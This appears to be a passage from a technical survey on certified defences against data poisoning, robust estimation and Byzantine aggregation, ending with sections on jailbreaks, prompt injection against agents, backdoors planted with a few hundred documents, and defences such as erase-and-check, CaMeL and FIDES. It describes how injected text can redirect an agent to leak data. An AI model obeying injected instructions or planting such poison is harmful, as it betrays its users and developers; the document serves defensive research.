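A unanimous vote of $k$ models can certify at most $k/2$ changes, so certifying many changes requires splitting the training data into many parts, which leaves each model with fewer examples. Digits are easy enough that 3,000 models trained on 20 pictures each still classify them well by vote. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 parts leaves 200 pictures per model, and the weaker models disagree so often that the number of certified changes falls from 9 to 5. With 1,000 parts, clean accuracy is below 50%.

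The figures improve greatly if the attacker can change labels but not pictures. The developer can then train a shared network on all the pictures, without their labels, to extract useful features. Each voter needs only a few labels to link those features to the classes. With CIFAR-10 split into 1,000 parts, the vote reached 89.02% clean accuracy and certified half of the test pictures against 392 changed labels. This certificate holds only if the pictures are genuine, because a poisoned picture could corrupt the shared network and, through it, every voter.

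Later work has tried to get stronger certificates from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each record to train several models, in a fixed pattern. Two poisoned records may affect some of the same models, and the certificate accounts for this overlap. Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the records, which gives certificates that hold with high probability.

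In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that one changed label is enough to change a model's vote. They calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand, then find the fewest label changes that would overturn the ensemble's result. In the example with 50 parts, an attacker has to change at least 14 votes. If each vote takes at least three changed labels, the attacker needs at least 42, and the certificate rises from 13 changed labels to 41.

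This calculation is feasible for idealised networks of infinite width, whose training is equivalent to a much simpler method called kernel regression. Kernel regression outputs a weighted sum of the training labels, so the effect of changing each label can be calculated directly. On CIFAR-10, using ten parts with this analysis certified 26.5% more label changes for the median test picture than using 1,000 parts without it. The equivalence is only approximate for real networks, which have finite width.

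Splitting the training data works badly when records depend on one another. In a graph, such as a social network, each part loses many of the links that make the data meaningful. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that when both labels and links were under attack, the data could typically be split into at most about ten parts, and hardly any usable certified accuracy remained against even one poisoned label or link.

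### Adding noise to the training labels

Randomised smoothing certifies predictions against altered inputs. In 2020, Rosenfeld and colleagues applied it to training labels. Conceptually, the developer flips each training label with probability $q$, trains a classifier on the result, repeats this many times, and returns the most common prediction.

For a task with two classes, a simple argument shows why this helps when $q$ is below one half. If an attacker flips one label, any particular set of noisy labels becomes at most $(1-q)/q$ times as likely as before. If the classifier originally gave the wrong answer with probability $1-p$, then after $r$ flips that probability is at most

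$$\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{r}(1-p).$$

The prediction stands as long as this is below one half. With $q = 0.4$ and $p = 0.99$, each flip multiplies the bound by 1.5. Nine flips raise it from 1% to about 38%, and a tenth would take it to 58%, so the prediction is safe against nine. With $q = 0.1$, each flip multiplies the bound by nine, and the prediction is safe against only one. More noise gives stronger protection, but the learner then has to get the answer right when 40% of its labels are wrong. (A sharper argument certifies more flips from the same numbers.)

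Smoothing trains every classifier on all the labels, with some flipped at random, and its guarantee comes from a bound on how far an attacker can shift the probabilities. For voting, each model is trained with only a few labels, and the guarantee comes from counting how many models the attacker can reach. Smoothing would require training a very large number of networks to estimate the probabilities, so Rosenfeld and colleagues used linear classifiers, for which they could calculate the average result without sampling. In Levine and Feizi's comparison, this smoothing method certified half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures against 175 label flips, compared with 392 for voting. On MNIST, the figures were under 200 for smoothing and 645 for voting.

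The most striking certificate in that comparison is for telling handwritten 1s from 7s. Levine and Feizi sorted the pictures into two groups by similarity and used the labels only to decide which group contained the 1s, so it was enough for most labels to be correct. The classifier was right on 95.5% of test pictures, and none of those correct predictions would change if an attacker flipped up to 5,952 of the 13,007 training labels, or nearly 46%.

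Adding noise to the training pictures themselves has been far less effective. Levine and Feizi cite a method by Weber and colleagues whose largest certificate for the same two digits allowed a total change equivalent to two pixels, spread over all 13,007 pictures.

### Tracking every possible training run

Voting and smoothing both replace the single model that a developer would normally train. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) aims to certify ordinary training instead. It assumes that the attacker can make limited changes to the training records or replace a few of them with arbitrary ones. The method starts from the model's known initial parameters. At each training step, it calculates the range of gradients that this poisoning could produce and updates a range for every parameter. The final ranges contain every model that the attacker could have produced,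 so the defender can check whether all of those models make the same prediction.

The ranges tend to become too wide because simple interval arithmetic treats each appearance of a variable as independent, so it does not reduce $x - x$ to zero. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and a training step $w \leftarrow w - 0.1(w - 1)$. If poison has left $w$ uncertain, each clean step reduces the uncertainty by 10%. But because $w$ appears twice, simple interval arithmetic widens the range by 10% at each step. After 100 steps, the calculated range is almost 14,000 times as wide as at the start, while the true range has shrunk to almost nothing.

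Sosnin and colleagues can tighten the ranges with mixed-integer programming, a technique for optimisation problems that include yes-or-no choices, but this takes more computation. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the gradient-based bounds become useless within a few training steps, especially with more than two classes, and that the approach has been tested only on small networks.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids the widening by writing the whole training run as one optimisation problem. Its variables include the attacker's choice of records, the parameters after every step, and the errors of the finished model. The solver searches for the most damaging attack while lowering an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. When the damage from the worst attack found equals that limit, the certificate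 is exact. It applies only to one set of initial parameters and one order of the training data.

The experiments used models with a single linear layer, trained on 80 to 320 records. On a set of 100 artificial points in two interleaved half-moons, the solver found the exact answer within an hour for attacks that flipped up to five labels. For six or more flips, it produced a valid limit, though not necessarily the tightest. Earlier methods that track ranges, including Abstract Gradient Training, certified an accuracy of 0% in all these experiments. The paper attributes this to the small data sets, in which each poisoned record has more influence.

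*Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2025) covers much larger models, with up to about 11 million parameters. The attacker may alter any share of the training images, each by at most a distance $\delta$, but may not change the labels. The certified property is that accuracy on the whole test set does not fall below a chosen level.

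Taheri and colleagues use a barrier certificate, an idea from control theory. A barrier is a function of the model's parameters that is zero or negative at the start of training and positive for every model whose accuracy is too low. If no permitted training step can take the function from zero or below to a positive value, training can never reach one of those inaccurate models. They train a small network to act as the barrier, using thousands of models that they poisoned themselves, and then check it on new poisoned training runs.

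| Collection and model | Share of pictures altered | Limit per picture | Certified accuracy | Possible exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 100% | $\ell_\infty$ 0.13 | 90% | 0.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers), ResNet | 90% | $\ell_2$ 0.92 | 75% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 20% | $\ell_2$ 0.52 | 70% | 1.5% |

As the last column shows, these certificates are much weaker than those from voting. For CIFAR-10, the barrier passed on 600 randomly drawn runs. If it failed on more than 1.5% of such runs, the chance of seeing no failure in 600 would be below 0.01%. This bound is valid only for runs drawn in the same way, which Taheri and colleagues generated with known attacks, and a real attacker does not choose poison at random. They describe their guarantee as worst-case, but their proof gives only an average over sampled attacks.

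### How much poison any defence could tolerate

The certified numbers might be small because the methods are crude or because nothing better is possible. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit that would apply to every defence. They conjecture that if the most efficient learning method needs $n$ clean records to predict a particular input accurately, no defence trained on $N$ records can tolerate more than $N/n$ poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. The attacker is assumed to know the distribution of the clean data and to be able to both insert and delete records.

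If the conjecture is right, voting is close to the best possible defence. If each model is trained on its own $n$ of the $N$ records, $N/n$ models vote, and a prediction with a clear majority withstands a number of changes proportional to $N/n$.

Wang and colleagues prove results of this form for simple tasks. In one task, the learner must memorise the label of each of $m$ unrelated inputs separately. Only one record in $m$ concerns any given input, so the learner needs about $m$ records to have a good chance of seeing it, and an attacker can make its label impossible to learn by tampering with about one record in $m$.

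More generally, suppose the correct prediction differs between two possible worlds. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between their data distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. The learner needs at least a number of records proportional to $1/d$ to tell the worlds apart with reasonable confidence. An attacker can make $N$ records from one world look exactly like records from the other by changing $dN$ of them on average. So the closer the two worlds are, the more data the learner needs, and the smaller the fraction of the records the attacker has to change.

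This argument doesn't prove the conjecture, because the learner may need many more than $1/d$ records. Suppose every record concerns the same input, and 55% of the records have the correct label. Finding the majority label with 90% confidence takes about 160 records. With 100,000 records, the conjecture would put the limit at roughly 600 poisoned ones, give or take a constant factor. But the correct label leads by about 10,000, so a simple count of all the labels withstands nearly 10,000 insertions. The discrepancy grows without limit as the split approaches 50–50, so no constant factor can account for it. The conjecture is therefore more plausible for tasks with reliable labels. (Voting does well even here, since counting the labels amounts to a vote with one record per part.)

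The experiments support the practical advice more than the limit, because better learners would strengthen voting whether or not some other defence could beat it. Wang and colleagues trained the voters on a wider variety of automatically altered copies of their pictures. On CIFAR-10, this gave the same accuracy from half the data, so they could double the number of parts, and the certified number of changes roughly doubled. On traffic signs, the certified number more than tripled.

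A nearest-neighbour method, which classifies a picture by the most similar training examples, tolerated far more poison than voting in cases where low clean accuracy was acceptable. When Wang and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour method for the individual voters, with the same hand-designed measure of similarity, voting became about as robust, so the other defence's advantage had come from its more efficient learner.

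### Language models and the size of real training sets

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends voting to models that write text. A language model produces one token at a time, and each token affects all the later ones, so the models vote on each token and add the winner to the text before voting on the next. The certificate for a whole answer is only as strong as the weakest certificate among its tokens.

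Many changes of wording are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker also certify that an attacker cannot cause a particular harmful output. Causing a particular output usually takes more poison than causing any change at all. In the vote of 36 to 9, if a harmful option had no votes, the attacker would have to switch at least 18 models to it before it could win, compared with 14 for the runner-up.

The largest test used 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model, each fine-tuned on a separate part of a dataset of 50,000 examples of software tool use. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the copies' vote choose a different valid tool call. The vote chose the right tool for 67% of requests, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. On a single graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, though running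 the copies in parallel would remove most of the delay.

The 500 models agree so often partly because they all start from the same checkpoint. The certificate does not cover the data used to train that checkpoint, and a backdoor already in the checkpoint could affect all 500 votes.

The certificates were weaker for preference data, which records people's choices between two answers and is used to make models helpful and harmless. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies of models with one to four billion parameters on this kind of data. Against nine changes to the data, a plain vote certified the first token of 10–46% of answers. Adding a run-off between the two leading candidates raised this to 42–62%. Even with the run-off, the certified part of an answer averaged about eight tokens against one change and about one token against nine.

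In practice, the vote may resist much more poison than its certificate covers. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any certificate from 20 voters could cover, the attack succeeded at most 6% of the time against the vote, compared with up to 49% against single models.

All these certificates concern data used to adapt a finished model. None of the methods described here has certified a large language model's main training run, and voting would be hard to use for that purpose. Certifying a prediction against 250 poisoned documents, the number that planted a backdoor in models of every size in the study described earlier, requires at least 500 models in complete agreement. Each would learn from 0.2% of the text, and all 500 would have to run for every token.

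An attacker who controls a fixed share of the data is even harder to guard against. Malicious Wikipedia edits could reach an estimated share of about 0.27% of one common training collection. If that share applied to documents, a vote could withstand the attack only if the data were split into parts averaging at most 185 documents each, or about half that if each edit counts as a deletion and an insertion. Nobody knows how to train a capable language model from scratch on so few documents, although a digit classifier can learn something useful from 20 pictures.

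## Robust estimation: learning well when a fraction of the data is corrupt

Robust estimation, a branch of statistics that dates from the 1960s, gives guarantees in terms of the fraction of the data that is corrupt, whereas voting certificates use the number of poisoned records. A typical theorem guarantees that if at most 5% of the data is corrupt, an estimate computed from all of it is close to the true value. The guarantee requires the uncorrupted data to follow a specified type of distribution, and it covers the estimate as a whole, not the answer to any particular input.

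### Contamination and the breakdown point

The mean of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 is 4, and so is the median, the middle value in order of size. If an attacker changes the 6 to 1,000, the mean rises to 202.8 and the median stays at 4. Changing the 2 to 1,000 instead would move the median to 5. An attacker who changes two values still cannot move the median outside the range of the unchanged values, but one who changes three can set it to any number.

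*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) informally defines the breakdown point as the fraction of the data an attacker must control to corrupt an estimate completely. It is one half for the median and zero for the mean, which a single bad value can corrupt completely in a sample of any size.

The contamination model specifies how the attacker may use his fraction $\epsilon$. In Huber's model, he adds corrupt points without seeing the honest ones. In the strong contamination model, he inspects the whole sample and then replaces up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of it with anything he likes, so he can also delete honest data that would hinder the attack.

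The theorems need an assumption about the honest data because an attacker can remove rare values that strongly affect the mean. If 99% of the honest values are 0 and 1% are 1,000, the true mean is 10. An attacker who can replace 1% of the sample can turn every 1,000 into a 0, and no method can then discover that the mean was not 0. The theorems therefore assume that the mean doesn't depend too heavily on a few extreme values, for example because the honest data follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution or at least have a limited variance.

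### Why medians fail in high dimension

The obvious way to extend the median to a picture or a gradient, which consists of thousands to billions of numbers, is to take the median of each coordinate separately. Suppose the clean points follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 in each of $d$ coordinates. If 10% of all points are corrupt and lie far out on the same side in every coordinate, each median moves by about 0.14. The estimate therefore moves by about $0.14\sqrt{d}$ in $\ell_2$ distance, which is 14 for $d = 10{,}000$.

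The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, has the same weakness (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019, *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*). The Tukey median avoids it by taking every direction into account, but computing it is NP-hard.

Throwing out distant points doesn't solve the problem either. In $d = 10{,}000$ dimensions, nearly every uncorrupted point lies about $\sqrt{d} = 100$ from the true mean, because small deviations in many coordinates add up. An attacker who controls 10% of the data can place all of those points at distance 100 in a single direction. None of them is unusually far out, but together they move the sample mean by 10.

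### One filtering step

Honest points scatter in all directions and largely cancel out. Corrupt points can move the mean far only if they pull in the same direction, and this increases the variance along that direction. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the points moves the mean by $\delta$, those points must lie $\delta/\epsilon$ from the true mean on average, measured along the direction of the shift. They therefore contribute at least

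$$\epsilon\left(\frac{\delta}{\epsilon}\right)^2 = \frac{\delta^2}{\epsilon}$$

to the average squared distance from the true mean. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues used this to build the first efficient algorithms whose error does not grow with the dimension.

In the example, the filter first finds the direction in which the data vary most. This is the attacker's direction, and the variance along it is about 900, compared with about 1 for honest data. Along this direction, the honest points lie around 0, the corrupt ones at 100 and the sample mean at 10. The filter then looks for a distance from the sample mean beyond which there are far more points than a Gaussian distribution could produce. Practically no honest point is more than 15 away, and every corrupt one is 90 away, so the filter discards the corrupt points. It recomputes the mean and the variances and repeats the process until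 no direction has an abnormal variance.

A more careful attacker moves the corrupt points closer. At distance 3 they raise the variance to about 1.7, which still stands out in a large sample. At distance 1 the variance stays at about 1 and the filter finds nothing, but the mean moves by only 0.1.

The spectral-signature filter works in a similar way, but its proof covers only poison that stands out. The filter for robust mean estimation doesn't have to catch all the poison, because points that don't stand out can't move the mean far. It may also remove some clean points, though in the basic version at least two thirds of the points it removes are corrupt.

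Diakonikolas and Kane give the following rates against the strong attacker. The sample sizes and errors omit constant factors, and some sample sizes also omit logarithmic factors.

| Assumption about the honest data | Error of the estimated mean | Sample size | Error for $\epsilon$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 1 in every direction, extremes as rare as in a Gaussian | $\epsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)}$ | $d/\epsilon^2$ | 0.02 |
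| Variance 1 in every direction, bounded fourth moments | $\epsilon^{3/4}$ | $d/\epsilon^{3/2}$ | 0.03 |
| Variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction | $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}$ | $d/\epsilon$ | $0.1\sigma$ |

Under these assumptions, no method can improve on the error rates by more than a constant factor, however much data it has. For the last row, the sample of zeros and thousands shows why. Its standard deviation is about 100, and corrupting 1% of it hid an error of 10, or $0.1\sigma$.

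Some methods can tolerate a large fraction of corrupt data. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) describes an efficient method with a breakdown point of about 28% for Gaussian data. Theorists have also proved links between this kind of robustness and differential privacy.

### A limit for every learner

For classifiers, Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved how much damage is unavoidable. If each training example is corrupt with probability $\eta$, the attacker can in the worst case force an error rate of at least

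$$\frac{\eta}{1-\eta},$$

or about 11% for 10% corruption. This is the classical limit on the tolerable fraction, $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, solved for the error.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a proof that needs only two possible inputs, $u$ and $v$, where $v$ makes up one ninth of honest data. The learner knows the label of $u$ and must learn whether the label of $v$ is "stop" or "go". Of 1,000 training examples, 900 are honest, with about 800 copies of $u$ and 100 of $v$. The attacker adds 100 copies of $v$ with the wrong label. The learner now has 100 copies of $v$ labelled "stop" and 100 labelled "go", whichever label is correct. A wrong guess means an error on one ninth of all future inputs, and more data doesn't help because the proportions stay the same.

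According to *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026), choosing the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training data comes close to this limit, although finding that rule may take too much computation. The limit assumes that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. A classifier that chooses its answer for $v$ by coin toss has an error rate of 5.6%, half the limit, and Blanc constructed a learner that halves the error in general with a reasonable amount of data. If the attacker may also choose which honest examples to replace, the best guarantees at 10% corruption are error rates of 20% for fixed answers and 15% for randomised ones.

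These are worst cases over all possible honest data, and real data can be much easier to learn from. Adding 30% poison to a clean data set gives a worst-case limit of 30%, but the outlier-removal bound for telling handwritten 1s from 7s was 7%, because the two digits form well-separated groups. The attacker's freedom also matters. Diochnos notes that when labels flip at random, learning can succeed at any flip rate below one half.

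### Why a chosen input stays exposed

In the two-input proof, all of the error falls on $v$. The classifier is right on 89% of inputs, but an attacker who only wanted it to misclassify $v$ has succeeded. Labelling $v$ by coin toss halves the average error but still gets $v$ wrong half the time.

An attacker can hide the label of a rare input by corrupting less data than a common one would require. If $v$ makes up one input in 10,000, corrupting about one training example in 10,000 is enough, and the classifier can still be 99.99% accurate. Kearns and Li remark that a learner may "ignore" very unlikely examples because they contribute so little error. This is reasonable if inputs arrive at random, but an attacker can submit $v$ every time. A voting certificate avoids this problem because it protects the particular input it was computed for.

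Backdoors are an extreme case, since honest data hardly ever contain the trigger. In the 250-document attack on language models, the poison made up as little as 0.00016% of the training text. At that fraction, even the weakest bound in the table would limit the error in an estimated mean to about $0.001\sigma$. A backdoor can still work when its average effect is that small.

### Training across many machines

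In federated learning, participants such as hospitals or phones train a shared model without handing over their data. Each computes a gradient on its own records and sends it to a server, which averages the gradients and updates the model. A hostile participant can send any numbers it likes in place of its gradient. Researchers call such participants Byzantine, after a problem in distributed computing about generals who cannot trust one another.

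Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single hostile participant who knows the other gradients can make the average gradient any vector he chooses. They proposed Krum, a rule that tolerates up to $f$ hostile participants out of $n$. The server scores each gradient by the sum of its squared distances to the $n-f-2$ nearest others, and uses only the gradient with the lowest score.

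In a simple example, seven participants, up to two of them hostile, each send a gradient that is a single number. The honest ones send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and two hostile ones both send 50, so the average is about 15. Krum scores each value by the sum of its squared distances to its three nearest neighbours and selects the value with the lowest score. Each hostile value has the other as one neighbour, but its next two are honest values almost 49 away, so its score is high. Krum selects 0.9, which is close to the honest average of 1.02.

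The proof requires $n > 2f+2$, honest gradients that all come from the same distribution, and a true gradient that is large compared with the noise. With seven participants, two of them hostile ($n = 7$, $f = 2$), the true gradient must be more than seven times as long as the typical error in an honest participant's gradient. Larger batches reduce the noise, but the true gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so the condition eventually fails.

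Practitioners usually prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring gradients. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that it is robust. They measure the worst-case squared distance between a rule's output and the average of the honest gradients, as a multiple of their variance. By their formulas, with 100 participants, ten of them hostile, this multiple is between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.6 for MultiKrum when it averages 90 gradients. No rule can guarantee a multiple below 0.125 in this setting.

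The variance in this measure is a total over all coordinates, so the permitted error can still be very large for a large network. Filtering bounds the error in terms of the largest variance in any one direction, but the original algorithms were too slow for long gradients. Defenders therefore split the gradients into short pieces and filtered each one. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, showed that the errors of the pieces add up, which brings back the factor of $\sqrt{d}$. With 20% of the gradients corrupt, their attack cut accuracy from over 80% to below 10% in several tests.

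Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, made filtering much faster by approximating the direction of greatest variance. Their proof assumes that less than one twelfth of the gradients are corrupt. In tests, the method stopped ten known attacks and reduced accuracy by at most 2% when there was no attack. Large layers remain difficult, and *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) reports having to split them even with this filter. The server must also read the individual gradients, which encrypted aggregation normally hides.

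### When honest participants differ

When a server receives nine similar gradients and one very different one, the outlier may come from an attacker or from a children's hospital among nine general ones. If the server discards it, the model may learn nothing about children, but a server that keeps every outlier has no defence against attackers.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out what this ambiguity costs. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of honest participant $i$ and $\bar g$ the honest average. They assume that the honest gradients differ by a limited amount,

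$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|g_i-\bar g\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\|\bar g\|^2,$$

where $G$ limits the differences that remain when the average gradient is zero, and $B$ limits how fast they grow with it. The breakdown point then falls from $1/2$ to $1/(2+B^2)$, which is one third for $B=1$ and one sixth for $B=2$. Below that point, any method still has a worst-case error proportional to

$$\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2.$$

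With ten hostile participants out of 100, raising $B$ from 0 to 2 doubles this error. Without a limit on the differences, no guarantee is possible. The server cannot measure $G$ and $B$ reliably because it cannot identify the honest gradients.

### From averages to deep networks

Robust aggregation protects each training step, but the user depends on the final model. If the loss has a single valley, Allouah and colleagues show that training ends near its bottom. A deep network's loss has many valleys, so the guarantee is only that training reaches a point where the average honest gradient is small. A model with a backdoor can meet this condition as well as a clean one can.

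Individual predictions are also harder to protect in deep networks. In a linear classifier, an error of length $r$ in the weights changes the score of an input $x$ by at most $r\|x\|$, so it cannot change a prediction whose score is further than that from the decision threshold. For deep networks, the known bounds on the effect of such an error are usually too loose to be useful.

A server may also have too few gradients for a tight error bound. For example, it may have 1,000 gradients with a million entries each. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the measured variance of the honest gradients will by chance be about 1,000 times the true variance in some direction, which makes the filter's error bound about 30 times as large. Lee and colleagues also caution that some attacks may shift each step only slightly and still succeed over the whole of training. Their proof doesn't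 cover such attacks.

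## Language models and agents, where the input can be any text

Certificates for images hold only if the change stays within a limit, such as 8/255 per pixel. Text has no natural equivalent. An attacker who wants a language model to do something harmful can add a paragraph to the request, translate it or rewrite it completely, and it doesn't matter if the result looks odd to a person. Earlier certificates for text classifiers covered only small edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) points out that these certificates don't cover attacks that append a string of tokens, which may be longer than the request. Useful guarantees for text have to rely on a different limit, such as how many tokens an attacker can add or what a system can do after reading them.

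### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model do something its developer has forbidden, such as help with making a weapon. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the model reads while working for the user, who is usually the victim. Prompt injection is most dangerous for agents, which are systems that let a language model use tools, for example to send emails or transfer money.

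Prompt injection resembles an older problem with databases. Websites used to paste a visitor's input into a database command, so a visitor could type extra commands and the database would run them. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the input. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that this doesn't work inside a language model, because the model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, and natural language has no grammar that separates them.

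### Training and filtering

Adversarial training for language models means fine-tuning on prompts that contain attacks, paired with the responses the developer wants. Developers also use classifiers to screen a model's input or output, although an injection can also manipulate a classifier that is itself a language model. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections with adaptive attacks and bypassed all of them, most with success rates above 90%.

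A low success rate per attempt gives little protection if the attacker can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for its 2025 model Claude Opus 4.5, working as a coding agent. Adaptive injections succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed in more than 99% of cases, so some cases were probably much harder to attack than others.

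Spotlighting, a simpler defence, marks outside text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, analysed it with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. Without any assumption about which text the model obeys, the agent can leak secrets whatever marking the developer uses. The agent is secure under the assumption that the model ignores instructions in marked text, but attackers try to make the model follow those instructions.

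### A certificate for detecting harmful requests

Kumar and colleagues developed erase-and-check, a way to certify a filter against added text. It works with any classifier that labels prompts harmful or safe. In its simplest form, it runs the classifier on the prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. It rejects the prompt if the classifier labels any of these versions harmful.

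Suppose an attacker appends a string of at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request $P$. The shortened versions, made by erasing up to $d$ tokens from the end of the prompt, then include $P$ itself. If the classifier recognises $P$ as harmful, the attacker cannot hide it with any such string. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 21 runs of the classifier cover all of the about $10^{90}$ possible strings of 20 tokens.

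For harmful requests drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{H}$, and with 1 standing for "harmful" and 0 for "safe", the guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{H}}\big[\text{erase-and-check}(P+\alpha)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{H}}\big[\text{classifier}(P)\big] \quad\text{for all } |\alpha|\le d.$$

The defender therefore only needs to measure how often the classifier catches harmful requests with no added text. Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2 as the classifier and certified detection of 92% of 520 harmful requests. A smaller classifier they trained for the task caught all 120 of its test requests.

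These percentages don't depend on $d$, but the amount of computation depends on both $d$ and where the attacker may add tokens. The table shows how many versions the method has to check to cover up to six added tokens.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Prompt of 20 tokens | Prompt of 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 7 | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 106 | 586 |
| Scattered anywhere | 60,460 | about 1.3 billion |

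When the added tokens could be scattered through the prompt, the smaller classifier took 0.32 seconds per prompt to cover two of them and 28 seconds to cover six. More checks also raise the chance of a false alarm, because a harmless prompt gets through only if the classifier passes every shortened version. With Llama 2 and up to 20 tokens erased from the end, 97% of harmless prompts got through. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster when the method erased blocks from anywhere in the prompt. The smaller classifier stayed more accurate, probably because its training data included shortened versions of harmless prompts.

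The certificate assumes that removing the added tokens leaves the original request word for word. The threat model excludes attackers who reword the request or submit one from the 8% that Llama 2 misses. The method is also a poor fit for prompt injection. "Send the budget to this address" is an ordinary instruction when it comes from the user, and a filter that receives only the text cannot identify who wrote it.

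### Separating instructions from data

A system can track where text came from even if the language model inside it cannot. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses two language models and an ordinary software interpreter. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts work together.

Suppose Alice tells her agent: "Email the budget to Bob. His address is in the latest message about the project." The first model, the planner, sees this request but none of Alice's emails. It writes a short program:

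1. Fetch the latest message about the project.
2. Ask the second model to find Bob's address in it.
3. Email the budget to that address.

The interpreter runs the program. The second model reads the message but has no tools, and its answer goes into a variable whose value the planner never receives.

If an attacker wrote the message and hid an instruction in it to forward Alice's bank statements, the instruction has no effect, because no step in the program forwards them. But he might make the second model return his own address instead of Bob's, and the program would then email him the budget. To prevent this, CaMeL attaches to every value a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. If only Alice and Bob may read the budget, the interpreter refuses to send it to the attacker but will send it to Bob's real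 address.

A stricter policy might require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source. That would stop the attacker, but it would also block the legitimate email, because Bob's real address came from an untrusted message too. Alice would have to confirm the address herself.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the first part of the guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can use its tools only as specified in a program written from trusted information. Untrusted text may decide which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a branch. This holds for any text the attacker writes, with no limit on its length or its distance from an original text, even if the attacker fully controls the second model. It depends on correct records, sensible policies and an interpreter without bugs.

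### What the separation costs

Developers often test agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat applications. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and no attacks, it completed only 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22 cases the plan didn't do what the user had asked, and in at least 17 the policies blocked a harmless task.

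*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft that lets the planner see trusted results as it works and hides only the untrusted ones. Each piece of data has a label recording whether it is trusted and who may read it. Anything derived from two pieces of data is untrusted if either piece is, and only people allowed to read both may read it. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

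| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The unprotected agent carried out 152 of the attackers' injected tasks. With policy checks, neither agent carried out any. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

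Costa and colleagues suggest a compromise for tasks that depend on untrusted text. If the planner needs to know whether an email contains a meeting request, the second model may answer only yes or no. The attacker can make that answer wrong, but he cannot fit a new instruction into it. (The tests in the table did not use this feature.)

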